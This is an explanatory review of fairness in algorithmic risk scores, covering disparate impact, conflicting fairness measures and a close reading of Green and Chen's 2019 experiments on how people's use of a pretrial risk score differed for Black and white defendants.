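# Fair Algorithms, Bias Disclosure and Human Decisions: Green's 2019 Critique and the Evidence Since

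## Risk scores, disparate impact and three ways to make decisions fairer

After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. In many courtrooms, the judge sees a risk score, which is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is for one person. Here, the bad outcome is that the defendant misses the court date or commits a crime before the trial. The judge considers the score alongside the charge and the criminal record before deciding. Judges also see risk scores at sentencing, and lenders use them to estimate who will default on a loan. In the 1920s, researchers were already predicting which offenders would reoffend. Supporters hope that a standard procedure will check judges' prejudices and reduce the number of people in jail. Critics reply that the algorithm learns from records shaped by past discrimination.

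Fair risk scores can still lead to unfair decisions, because people choose how to use them. Until about 2019, most technical research focused on the algorithm, measuring whether its scores treated groups unequally and repairing them if they did. Suppose that a "high risk" label is equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and that a judge sees it on one defendant of each race whose cases are otherwise alike. If the judge jails the Black defendant but decides that the score is too harsh on the white one and sends the white one home, the outcome is unequal even though the score was even-handed. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a Computing Community Consortium (CCC) report on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, concludes that unless the decision maker strictly follows the algorithm, a fairness property of its output need not hold for the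 actual decisions. An algorithm that fails a fairness test can also improve on what people did without it, and the CCC report cites a résumé-screening tool that reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A rule or tool has a disparate impact when it appears neutral but produces markedly worse outcomes for one group. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the tool does not use race. Developers of criminal-justice scores commonly leave race out, but other features, such as a college or a postcode, can act as proxies, meaning that they stand in for a protected characteristic such as gender or race.

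The best-known threshold for disparate impact comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued joint guidelines on hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 1978). If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 74%, which is below the threshold.

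The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, though software developers often treat it as if it were. The agencies that issued it meant it as a rule of thumb for choosing which employers to examine, and courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. In a lawsuit, a statistical gap is only the first step. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would serve as well.

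The ratio also ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 67%. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its hiring would have counted as biased against men under the rule. Even at the larger firm, chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than one time in ten.

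The rule's official standing is now uncertain. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its civil-rights rules for bodies that receive federal funds. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional. That opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, the 80% ratio remains a convenient benchmark for researchers. They also use a broader term, demographic parity, which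 means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. A departure from parity can be reported as a ratio (74% in the hiring example) or as a difference (23 percentage points).

### Why fairness measures conflict

Demographic parity depends only on who gets the favourable decision. Two other measures also take later outcomes into account. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the bad outcome at the same rate in every group. The false positive rate is the share labelled high risk among people who would not have had the bad outcome. Calibration and equal false positive rates across groups both seem reasonable requirements, but a small example shows that they can conflict.

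Two hypothetical groups each contain 100 defendants, of whom 40 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A score labels each defendant "high" or "low". In both groups, 60% of those labelled high and 10% of those labelled low reoffend, so the score is calibrated. These figures determine how many people get each label. If *h* people in group A are labelled high, then 0.6*h* + 0.1(100 − *h*) must equal 40, so *h* is 60. The same calculation for group B gives 20.

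| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Labelled high | 60 (36 reoffend, 24 do not) | 20 (12 reoffend, 8 do not) |
| Labelled low | 40 (4 reoffend, 36 do not) | 80 (8 reoffend, 72 do not) |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders labelled low) | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

Among people who would not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to be labelled high risk. Among people who do reoffend, members of group B are more likely to be wrongly labelled low risk. If a judge released everyone labelled low risk and jailed everyone labelled high risk, 40% of group A and 80% of group B would be released. Group A's release rate would be half of group B's, far below the four-fifths threshold.

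One could equalize the false positive rates by picking 45 of the 60 high-risk people in group A at random and relabeling them low. Six of group A's 60 non-reoffenders would then carry the high label, which is 10%, the same as in group B. But 85 people in group A would now be labeled low, and 31 of them will reoffend. The low label would mean a 36% risk in group A and a 10% risk in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

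Much the same argument broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica analysed defendants from Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races, a property called predictive parity. (With only two labels, as in the example above, calibration guarantees predictive parity.) Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a tool with predictive parity will show the kind of gap ProPublica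 found.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the point with one equation. Write *p* for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of its high-labelled members who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 40%. If PPV is equal across groups and *p* is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. This holds wherever the cut-off for "high risk" is set, as long as PPV stays equal. Some critics said ProPublica set its cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found a substantial gap at the higher cut-off they preferred.

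Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the bad outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to one of those special cases. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of judges estimating risk by hand.

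Mathematics does not settle which measure should take priority. The case for calibration is that a judge can treat two people with the same score alike. The case for equal error rates focuses on defendants who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calculates how unequal false positive rates affect these defendants under a policy that gives everyone labelled high one penalty and everyone labelled low a lighter one. The expected difference between the groups is the difference in penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a "high" label meant 30 more days in jail, group A defendants who would not have reoffended would serve nine more days on average than such defendants in group B.

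All of these measures depend on records that usually show arrests, and an arrest is an imperfect and possibly biased indicator of crime. If the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, the figure of 40 reoffenders is too high, and a calibrated score will reproduce the error.

### Three interventions and what each assumes about the person

Real systems include a judge, unlike Chouldechova's mechanical policy, and this changes what a fairness intervention has to accomplish. A fairness intervention is any step meant to make algorithm-aided decisions fairer, and there are three main kinds.

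*Changing the algorithm.* Developers can drop a proxy variable, retrain the model or adjust its cut-offs until the output passes a chosen fairness test. Defendants benefit only if officials follow the new score, or depart from it in ways unrelated to the defendant's group. An official who trusts high scores more readily for one group can undo the correction.

*Disclosing the bias.* Bias disclosure means telling the officials who use an algorithm that its outputs treat groups unequally, and leaving them to make the correction. They have to work out which way to adjust, by how much, and in which cases. In the example above, a truthful warning would be that the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. It is hard to see how a judge should use that warning for a group A defendant labelled high, since the label means a 60% risk in both groups. If the warning were instead that arrest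 records overstate group A's offending, the judge would at least know which way to adjust.

*Requiring human review.* The algorithm stays as it is, but an official makes the final decision and can override the algorithm by departing from its recommendation. The assumption is that officials can recognise when the score is wrong and that their overrides are not themselves biased. Courts can also combine review with disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required a written warning about them.

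All three assumptions concern human behaviour, and very little of the early work on fair algorithms had tested them. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard University, started from this gap in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). They argued that the accuracy and fairness of a risk score are "of only indirect concern", and that it matters more whether the score makes the judge more accurate and fair. In the arrangement they called "algorithm-in-the-loop", a person decides with an algorithm's advice, and researchers evaluate the system by the person's decision rather than the algorithm's output. The name reverses "human-in-the-loop", in which people help a machine do its job better.

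In 2019 they therefore tested how people use risk scores and whether people use them differently for Black and white defendants. The participants were paid online volunteers rather than judges. They found that a calibrated score raised participants' predictions more when the defendant was Black.

Green and Chen's 2019 experiments did not test bias disclosure, because the researchers never told participants that the algorithm's score had a disparate impact. In the first experiment, two groups read the same descriptions of defendants, and one group also saw the score. The second compared several ways of presenting the score. The results are therefore relevant to changing the algorithm and to human review. Other researchers later ran experiments on disclosure.

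## The first 2019 experiment: a calibrated risk score and predictions about defendants

Green and Chen wanted to study how people use a risk score that an American court might plausibly adopt, so they built one to the usual standard. They started with a Department of Justice dataset on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties. They kept only defendants recorded as Black or white whom a court had released before trial, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Of the remaining 47,141 people, 29.8% broke the terms of their release by missing a court date, being arrested again, or both. Defendants whom judges thought too risky to release are therefore missing from the model and the rest of the study.

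The model used gradient boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It used five facts about each defendant, but not race or gender: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and any previous failure to appear in court. On records held back from training, its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.67, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen violator higher than a randomly chosen non-violator about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is mediocre in absolute terms but about as good as COMPAS and the other tools in use.

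The score was also calibrated. At every level from 10% to 60%, the full range of the model's output, Black and white defendants with the same score violated their release terms at statistically indistinguishable rates. But with 50% as the cut-off for "high risk", the false positive rate was 7.0% for Black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants. This reflects the known conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates when groups have different violation rates. In this data, 33.1% of Black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants had a violation.

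Green and Chen started with those figures, where a conventional fairness audit would end. They point out that their algorithm-in-the-loop approach has an odd implication for design, since an algorithm that looks worse on its own can sometimes lead people to better decisions.

### The task and the pay

Green and Chen drew a pool of 500 defendants, 303 Black and 197 white, from the held-back records. In June 2018 they recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for money. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or needed more than three attempts at a comprehension test, which left 554 people. About 80% of them were white and 7% Black, and most had a college degree.

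Each participant read 25 short profiles from the pool and predicted how likely each defendant was to commit a crime or miss court before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The profiles gave the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, because judges see those too. Green and Chen randomly assigned 250 participants to a control group, who saw only the profiles, and 304 to a treatment group, who also saw the score. Both groups judged the same 500 defendants. On average, about 12 control participants and 15 treatment participants assessed each defendant, so Green and Chen could compare predictions about the same defendant with and without the score.

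Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The bonus depended on a version of the Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. If the defendant complies, a prediction of 0% earns 1 and a prediction of 100% earns 0. A prediction of 50% earns 0.75 whatever the outcome. Under this formula, participants maximize their expected reward by reporting the probability they believe. For example, if a participant thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of a violation, answering 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.79. The expected reward would be 0.70 for answering 0% and 0.75 for answering 50%.

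The payments rewarded honest predictions, but the incentive was small. A perfect prediction earned eight cents, and over a whole session the average unaided participant's earnings differed from what the algorithm would have earned by about ten cents.

### Better than unaided, worse than the score

| | Control group (no score) | Treatment group (saw the score) | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
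| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate (cut-off 50%) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Seeing the risk score raised participants' average reward and led them to raise fewer false alarms. With 13,850 predictions in the data, chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. But participants who saw the score still did worse than the score itself. Of the 304 people in this treatment group, 195 would have earned more by copying the score for all 25 predictions, and only 72 did better than the score.

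In the pool of 500, 29.8% of defendants had a violation. By the arithmetic above, a participant who ignored every profile and answered 30% each time would have expected a reward of about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant earned when shown the score and not far short of the algorithm's reward. Participants without the score lost money mostly by predicting too high, and much of the score's effect was to lower predictions. When the score was below the control group's average prediction, the gap averaged 25 percentage points, compared with 11 points when it was above.

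*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reused the control group's 6,250 predictions and found that the algorithm was more accurate than the person in only 33% of them. The algorithm could still be more accurate on average because it avoids extreme predictions. For example, a person might predict a 10% risk where the algorithm predicts 30%. If the defendant complies, the person scores slightly higher, 0.99 to 0.91. If the defendant violates, the person scores much lower, 0.19 to 0.51. Since about seven in ten defendants comply, people can score higher in most cases and still have a lower average.

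This matters for human review because a reviewer is supposed to know which rounds are which, and Green and Chen's participants could not tell. Those who rated their confidence higher on a 1-to-5 scale in an exit survey did slightly worse. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants they saw, which varied a good deal between participants. Their ratings of its fairness were also unrelated to the gap between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. They did have a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them.

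In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a short summary of their experiments, Green and Chen (2020) drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. Agencies adopt an algorithm to improve on human judgment, then ask the same humans to catch its mistakes.

The conclusion may be right, but the test was harsh. Participants never learned what any defendant had gone on to do, so they had nothing to check the score against. Judging the score's fairness was even harder. A set of 25 profiles contains 17 or 18 people who will comply, and at a false positive rate of 10% the score wrongly flags fewer than two of them. The racial gap that participants were supposed to notice therefore depended on one or two people whose outcomes they could not see. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reports a similar experiment in which 531 laypeople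 learned the true outcomes of the first 14 cases. In those cases, their estimates of their own accuracy tracked their real accuracy reasonably well (a correlation of 0.49), but the relationship disappeared once the feedback stopped. The failure therefore seems to be at least partly due to a lack of information. Judges are only slightly better placed than the participants, since they never find out what the people they jailed would have done.

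### Influence: how far the score moved predictions

In the exit survey, 156 members of the treatment group described how they had used the score. About half started from the score and adjusted it, and 37% made their own prediction first and then moved it towards the score. The rest either followed the score completely or ignored it. Green and Chen based one measure of racial difference on each of the two common approaches.

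Influence fits the people who began with their own judgment. For a given defendant, let *c* be the control group's average prediction, *t* the treatment group's average prediction, and *r* the risk score. Then

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

The denominator is the difference between the unaided prediction and the score, and the numerator is how far people's predictions moved toward the score. Influence is 0 if the score changed nothing and 1 if people adopted it. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants for whom *r* and *c* were less than five points apart, because dividing by a very small number gives unstable results. For the others, influence averaged 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own view.

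When the score was lower than the unaided prediction, its influence was nearly the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 for one group and 0.60 for the other), and predictions fell by an average of 14 percentage points for both. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. This gap is the source of the paper's best-known figure, that the score influenced people 25.9% more strongly to raise their predictions about Black defendants than about white defendants (0.68 / 0.54 ≈ 1.26).

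Suppose that people without the score would put a defendant's risk at 30%, and the score is ten points higher, at 40%. The score's influence is 0.68 for a Black defendant, so the average prediction rises to 36.8%. For a white defendant the influence is 0.54, so the average rises to 35.4%, which is 1.4 points lower.

That small average difference can hide larger changes in individual predictions. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. If all of them began at 30% and each either stayed there or moved to 40%, then 68 in every 100 would move for the Black defendant and 54 for the white one. If judges responded the same way and detained people at 40%, they would detain the Black defendant in 14 more cases out of every 100.

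Someone who accepted the calibrated score in both cases would have answered 40% twice. Participants' predictions were closer to the score when the defendant was Black. The inequality arose because participants more often gave white defendants the benefit of the doubt when the score was unfavourable.

The gap has a p-value of 0.02, so if race made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 50. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true difference could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. When Green and Chen sorted defendants by the distance between the score and the unaided prediction, the racial difference was statistically significant only where the score was about ten points higher than the prediction, as in the example above. In those cases the ratio is unstable because its denominator is small.

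The absolute increase in predicted risk is a more reliable measure than the ratio, but the evidence for a racial difference in it is weaker. Where the score was higher, it raised the average prediction by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, with a p-value of 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When Green and Chen counted each participant's prediction separately instead of averaging by defendant, the increases were 7.7 and 6.4 points (the 20.3% difference that they also report), and the p-value fell to 0.003. The p-value of 0.076 is safer because the 25 predictions from one person are not independent of each other, and neither are the 15 predictions about one defendant.

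One result does favour the stronger reading. Green and Chen ran a regression on the cases where the score was higher and found that race still predicted influence when the defendant's record and the distance to the score were held fixed. Participants appear to have responded here to race itself and not only to factors correlated with it.

### Deviations and double-counting

The other measure, suited to participants who began with the score, records whether their final prediction was above, below or equal to it.

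| Participants' predictions compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average deviation | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

Participants accepted the score equally often for Black and white defendants. When they departed from it, their predictions were above and below the score equally often for Black defendants, but clearly more often below it for white defendants. The racial difference in average deviation is small, at 2.6 points, but clear in these data.

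The reason is uncertain. Green and Chen also ran a regression on the deviations and found no statistically significant effect of race. Upward deviations were more likely when the defendant was young, had been arrested for a violent crime, had more prior arrests and convictions, or had previously failed to appear, all of which the risk model already took into account.

Green and Chen call this double-counting. For example, a man with ten prior arrests might have a score of 40%. The model has already used the arrests, which are part of why the score is 40% and not 20%. A participant who sees "ten prior arrests" in the profile and answers 50% because of them has counted them twice. The participant may do the same for a white defendant with ten arrests. But in the pool of 500, Black defendants had an average of 4.2 prior arrests and white defendants 2.4, and 33% of Black defendants had previously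 failed to appear, against 19% of white defendants. Double-counting will therefore raise predictions for Black defendants more often even if participants ignore race, which is again a disparate impact, this time caused by the reader of the score.

If double-counting is most of the problem, hiding the defendant's race from the official, which is a remedy for prejudice, would do little. Showing which features the score already includes might help, and Green and Chen tried something like this in their follow-up, which compared six conditions.

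Deviations have another weakness as evidence about the score: they leave out the control group. They compare people's predictions with the algorithm's, not with what similar people would have predicted on their own. Suppose two defendants both have a score of 30%, but people who hadn't seen the score would put one, who has a long record, at 50% and the other, who has a short record, at 40%. If influence is 0.6 in both cases, the predictions become 38% and 34%. The remaining disagreement with the score is eight points for one defendant and four for the other, which shows up as a disparity even though the score narrowed the gap between the two predictions from ten points to four.

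### What the abstract supports

The experiment did not find that showing people the risk score raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants, though readers who see only the abstract will probably conclude that it did. Green and Chen write there that using risk assessments resulted in "higher risk predictions about black defendants" and lower ones about white defendants.

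Only a comparison with the control group can show what the score caused. In that comparison, predictions moved towards the score for both races, down where the score was lower and up where it was higher. The racial difference was in the upward shifts, which were larger for black defendants. The claim that the score led to lower predictions about white defendants rests instead on how far participants deviated from the algorithm, and even by that measure the average for white defendants was only 0.2 points below the score. Before the experiment, Green and Chen had predicted effects for both black and white defendants, but when they measured the score's influence they found only the one for black defendants.

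The gains in accuracy were also similar for Black and white defendants. Seeing the score closed 58.7% of the gap in average reward between the control group and the algorithm for Black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. For false positive rates, it closed 39.3% and 39.5% of the gap. Participants who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. But unaided participants and the algorithm also had higher false positive rates for Black defendants, so the score did not create the inequality.

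When the calibrated score was higher than participants' own estimates, they moved towards it somewhat more readily for Black defendants. Their departures from the score were also harsher on Black defendants, mainly because they counted criminal history a second time. These results are still an objection to the idea that people will use a calibrated score even-handedly. The 2020 summary describes the first result, on the score's influence, in much the same terms.

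Later writers have tended to repeat the broad version. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), a study of how the presentation of race affects such predictions, reports the finding that people with a risk tool were more likely to predict higher risk for Black defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a "disparate racial impact for high risk defendants". But the gap depended on the score being higher than the unaided guess, not on the risk being high, and a score can exceed the guess at 20% as easily as at 60%.

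*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, gives a stronger version, in which people follow the algorithm selectively, "often amplifying existing biases". The published figures do not show this for false alarms. Seeing the score moved people's false-alarm rates the same fraction of the way toward the algorithm's for both races, so the racial gap among people who saw it must have fallen between the gap among people who did not and the algorithm's own. The score could therefore have widened the gap only if the algorithm's gap was wider than that of people who did not see it.

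### Attempts to find the gap again

Fogliato and colleagues looked for disparate interactions and did not find them. In their experiment, which used sentencing records from Pennsylvania, participants predicted whether an offender would be rearrested within three years. The score had about the same influence on predictions for Black and white offenders, whether it was higher or lower than people's own estimates. This is weaker evidence against Green and Chen than it may seem, because Fogliato and colleagues had set a significance threshold of 0.001 in advance, far stricter than usual, and reported only whether each result met it. Green and Chen's p-value of 0.02 would not have met that threshold. Fogliato and colleagues' algorithm also used race as an input, unlike Green and Chen's.

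Noti and Chen (the same Yiling Chen) ran a larger experiment with 1,096 participants and the same Department of Justice data. In one arrangement, 220 people made a prediction, then saw the score and could revise their answer. Where the score was higher than the first answer, its influence was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white ones (p < 0.02). The influence gap therefore reappeared at a similar ratio, but the deviation gap did not. Participants' final predictions were slightly above the score for both races, and further above it for white defendants.

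In another arrangement, Noti and Chen trained a second model to show people the score only when it was likely to improve on their own answer. The influence gap disappeared. This may be partly because participants followed the advice much more closely, with average influence of 0.81 instead of 0.32, and people who nearly always take the advice have little room to take it selectively.

The influence finding therefore held up in one replication by a member of the original team but not in another by outsiders, who had set a very strict standard for success. The deviation finding is the less certain of the two, and it was also the one that race did not explain.

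### Laypeople predicting, judges deciding

Participants estimated a probability, with a few cents at stake, and made no decisions about defendants. Half of them finished the whole session, including the tutorial and surveys, within 12 minutes. Fogliato and colleagues timed each case in their own study and found a median of ten seconds per offender. Bail hearings can also be brief, but judges are accountable for the results.

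Judging also involves more than prediction. Fogliato and colleagues found that real sentencing decisions depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the chance of rearrest, so a gap in predictions need not produce an equal gap in sentences. This objection is weaker for pretrial release, which is why Green and Chen chose that setting. Guilt is not supposed to matter at that stage, and the judge's main question is much the same as the one participants answered.

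Green and Chen wrote in 2020 that experiments with volunteers like theirs "are no substitute for in situ evaluations". They thought race might weigh more heavily in court, because a judge sees a name and a face, while participants read only the word "black" or "white" in a line of text. But the effect could also be smaller, since judges have more experience, usually know more about the tool, and may ignore it. In a survey they cite, fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on what real judges decide. If judges mostly ignore a score, it has little influence that could differ by race, but they have many more occasions to deviate from it.

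## The second 2019 experiment: six ways of presenting the score

In their first experiment, Green and Chen showed people the score only as a number beside the defendant's profile. A court could present it in other ways, one of which might keep the gain in accuracy while reducing the unequal treatment, so Green and Chen compared six conditions in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They also added a second task, predicting which borrowers would default on a loan, to see whether the results held outside criminal justice.

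Green and Chen began by setting three standards. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it (accuracy). They should be able to tell how well they and the algorithm are doing, and rely on the algorithm more where it does well (reliability). Their response to it should not depend on race, gender or similar attributes (fairness). Human review depends on reliability. Green and Chen add that algorithms tend to fail on unusual cases and that datasets often under-represent minority groups, so an official who cannot spot errors may miss those that affect these groups.

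### The design

In March 2019 Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk for the pretrial task and 732 for the loans task. Each participant made predictions about 40 people from a pool of 300. Participants earned $2 plus up to five cents per prediction, under the same Brier rule as before. The pretrial model used the same records and the same five features as in the first experiment. For loans, Green and Chen trained a model on 206,913 loans that the company Lending Club issued in 2015, using facts such as income, credit score and interest rate. The loan records did not include race or gender, so Green and Chen could test fairness only in the pretrial task.

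To protect privacy, Green and Chen showed only pretrial defendants whose displayed details matched those of at least two other people in the data. In the resulting pool, 39.9% of Black defendants and 21.3% of white defendants had a violation, a much larger difference than in the full data.

Green and Chen assigned each participant at random to one of six conditions:

- No score. Participants saw only the profile.
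- Plain score. They saw the profile and the algorithm's prediction as a number.
- Score as default. The answer form came already filled in with the score, and participants could change it. Some courts treat the score as the presumptive answer in this way, though they also make judges justify a departure, which participants did not have to do.
- Own prediction first. Participants answered from the profile alone, then saw the score and answered again. Many people in the first experiment had worked in roughly this order unprompted.
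- Explanation. Alongside the score, participants saw which features had pushed it notably up or down. Green and Chen hoped this would stop people from counting a criminal record twice.
- Outcome feedback. After each prediction, participants learned what the person had actually done. No court could offer this at once, but it stands in for training.

### Accuracy, and why feedback hurt

Green and Chen reported accuracy as the share of the possible gain that each condition achieved. If *S* is the average Brier score in a condition, then

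gain = (*S* − *S* without the score) / (*S* of the algorithm − *S* without the score)

A gain of 0 means the score did not help, and a gain of 1 means people did as well as the algorithm alone.

| | Pretrial: average score | Pretrial: gain | Loans: average score | Loans: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
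| Own prediction first | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

The default and explanation conditions did not differ significantly from the plain score in either task. Predicting first did best in both, but it beat the plain score by only 0.03 standard deviations for pretrial release (p = 0.041) and 0.05 for loans (p = 0.019). Those p-values are too low, because with about 200 people per condition, effects this small can reach significance only if the test treats each person's 40 predictions as independent, which they are not. As in the first experiment, answering 30% every time would have beaten the plain score. Its expected average was 0.781, about the same as for the people who predicted first.

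Outcome feedback eliminated almost all of the score's benefit on the pretrial task, though it should have helped. Case outcomes are always yes or no, and after the first feedback many participants began to predict 0% or 100%. In the pretrial task, 42.9% of participants matched the score on their first prediction, but on average only 26.4% did so over the next 39. Predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common after the first prediction in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the loans task. The Brier rule heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so participants' accuracy scores fell.

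Most of the improvement from predicting first was present before participants saw the score for the case. Their initial answers in the pretrial task already averaged 0.772, against 0.750 for people who never saw a score. That difference was about 70% of the total improvement, and the share in the loans task was 75%. Green and Chen concluded that seeing the algorithm's predictions for earlier cases had trained people to predict better. This training effect has little to do with the order of the two steps.

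Noti and Chen later reran the predict-first condition with the same 300 defendants and cast some doubt on whether it trains people to predict better. People learned to imitate the algorithm, which never predicted 0%. Unaided participants predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Participants who always saw the score afterwards gave 0% in only 2.2% of their initial predictions. Their initial predictions moved closer to the algorithm's but not reliably closer to what defendants went on to do. The overall benefit did replicate. Final predictions averaged 0.770, against 0.719 with no advice and about 0.80 for the algorithm, so the advice closed roughly 0.6 of the gap, as in 2019. But Noti and Chen did not rerun the condition that simply showed the score, so their experiment cannot confirm that predicting first is better.

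### Nobody could tell when the score was right

In an exit survey, participants rated their confidence in their decisions and the accuracy of the score. More confident participants did not predict better in any condition. In the loans task, they did worse if they had predicted first or had the score as a default. Participants' ratings of the score also did not rise with its real accuracy on the 40 cases they saw. Among people who predicted first, ratings fell as accuracy rose in both tasks.

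The feedback condition gives the most reason to doubt that officials can monitor an algorithm. Unlike anyone in the first experiment, these participants learned every outcome, and they still judged the score no better. The form of the feedback may matter. When Fogliato and colleagues gave feedback that did help people estimate their own accuracy, they asked for a yes-or-no guess as well as a percentage, and the screen marked each guess in green or red. Someone who answers 40% and then learns that the defendant complied isn't told whether the answer was right. Participants also had little variation in accuracy to detect, because they all saw the same model and its accuracy differed between them only by chance.

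Green and Chen then checked whether the score influenced people more when it turned out to be more accurate. Across five conditions and two tasks, this happened only with explanations in the loans task. In three pretrial conditions (plain score, explanation and feedback), people relied on the score less when it was more accurate. The other six combinations showed no significant relationship.

This test is harsh because it judges people by outcomes they could not know. Suppose the score is 20% for two similar defendants, and a participant accepts it for both. If only the first complies, the prediction earns 0.96 for the first defendant and 0.36 for the second, so the participant's reliance looks wise only in the first case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes up a distinction by the researchers Fok and Weld, who argue for judging reliance by what a person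 could expect beforehand. By that measure, Green and Chen's participants still fell short, because in every condition of both tasks they would have done better on average by copying the score.

Noti and Chen's experiment suggests how much the missing ability could improve people's answers. One group saw the score only when it was closer to the truth than their own initial answer, which the researchers could arrange because they knew the outcomes. This group averaged 0.825, better than the algorithm alone. No real official or system has such hindsight, so this is an upper limit, but the improvement was much larger than from any change in presentation. Expertise may not supply the ability either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, whether this made their estimate better or worse.

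### Racial differences in the pretrial task

With the plain score, the racial difference from the first experiment appeared again and was much larger. When the score was higher than the unaided prediction, its influence (the share of the distance to the score that people moved) was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The gap grew from 0.14 in the first experiment to 0.38, mostly because influence fell sharply for white defendants. The direction was the same both times, but the gap varied so much between two similar experiments that it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The deviation gap, which compares how far final predictions were above or below the score for Black and white defendants, was steadier, at 2.6 points in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second.

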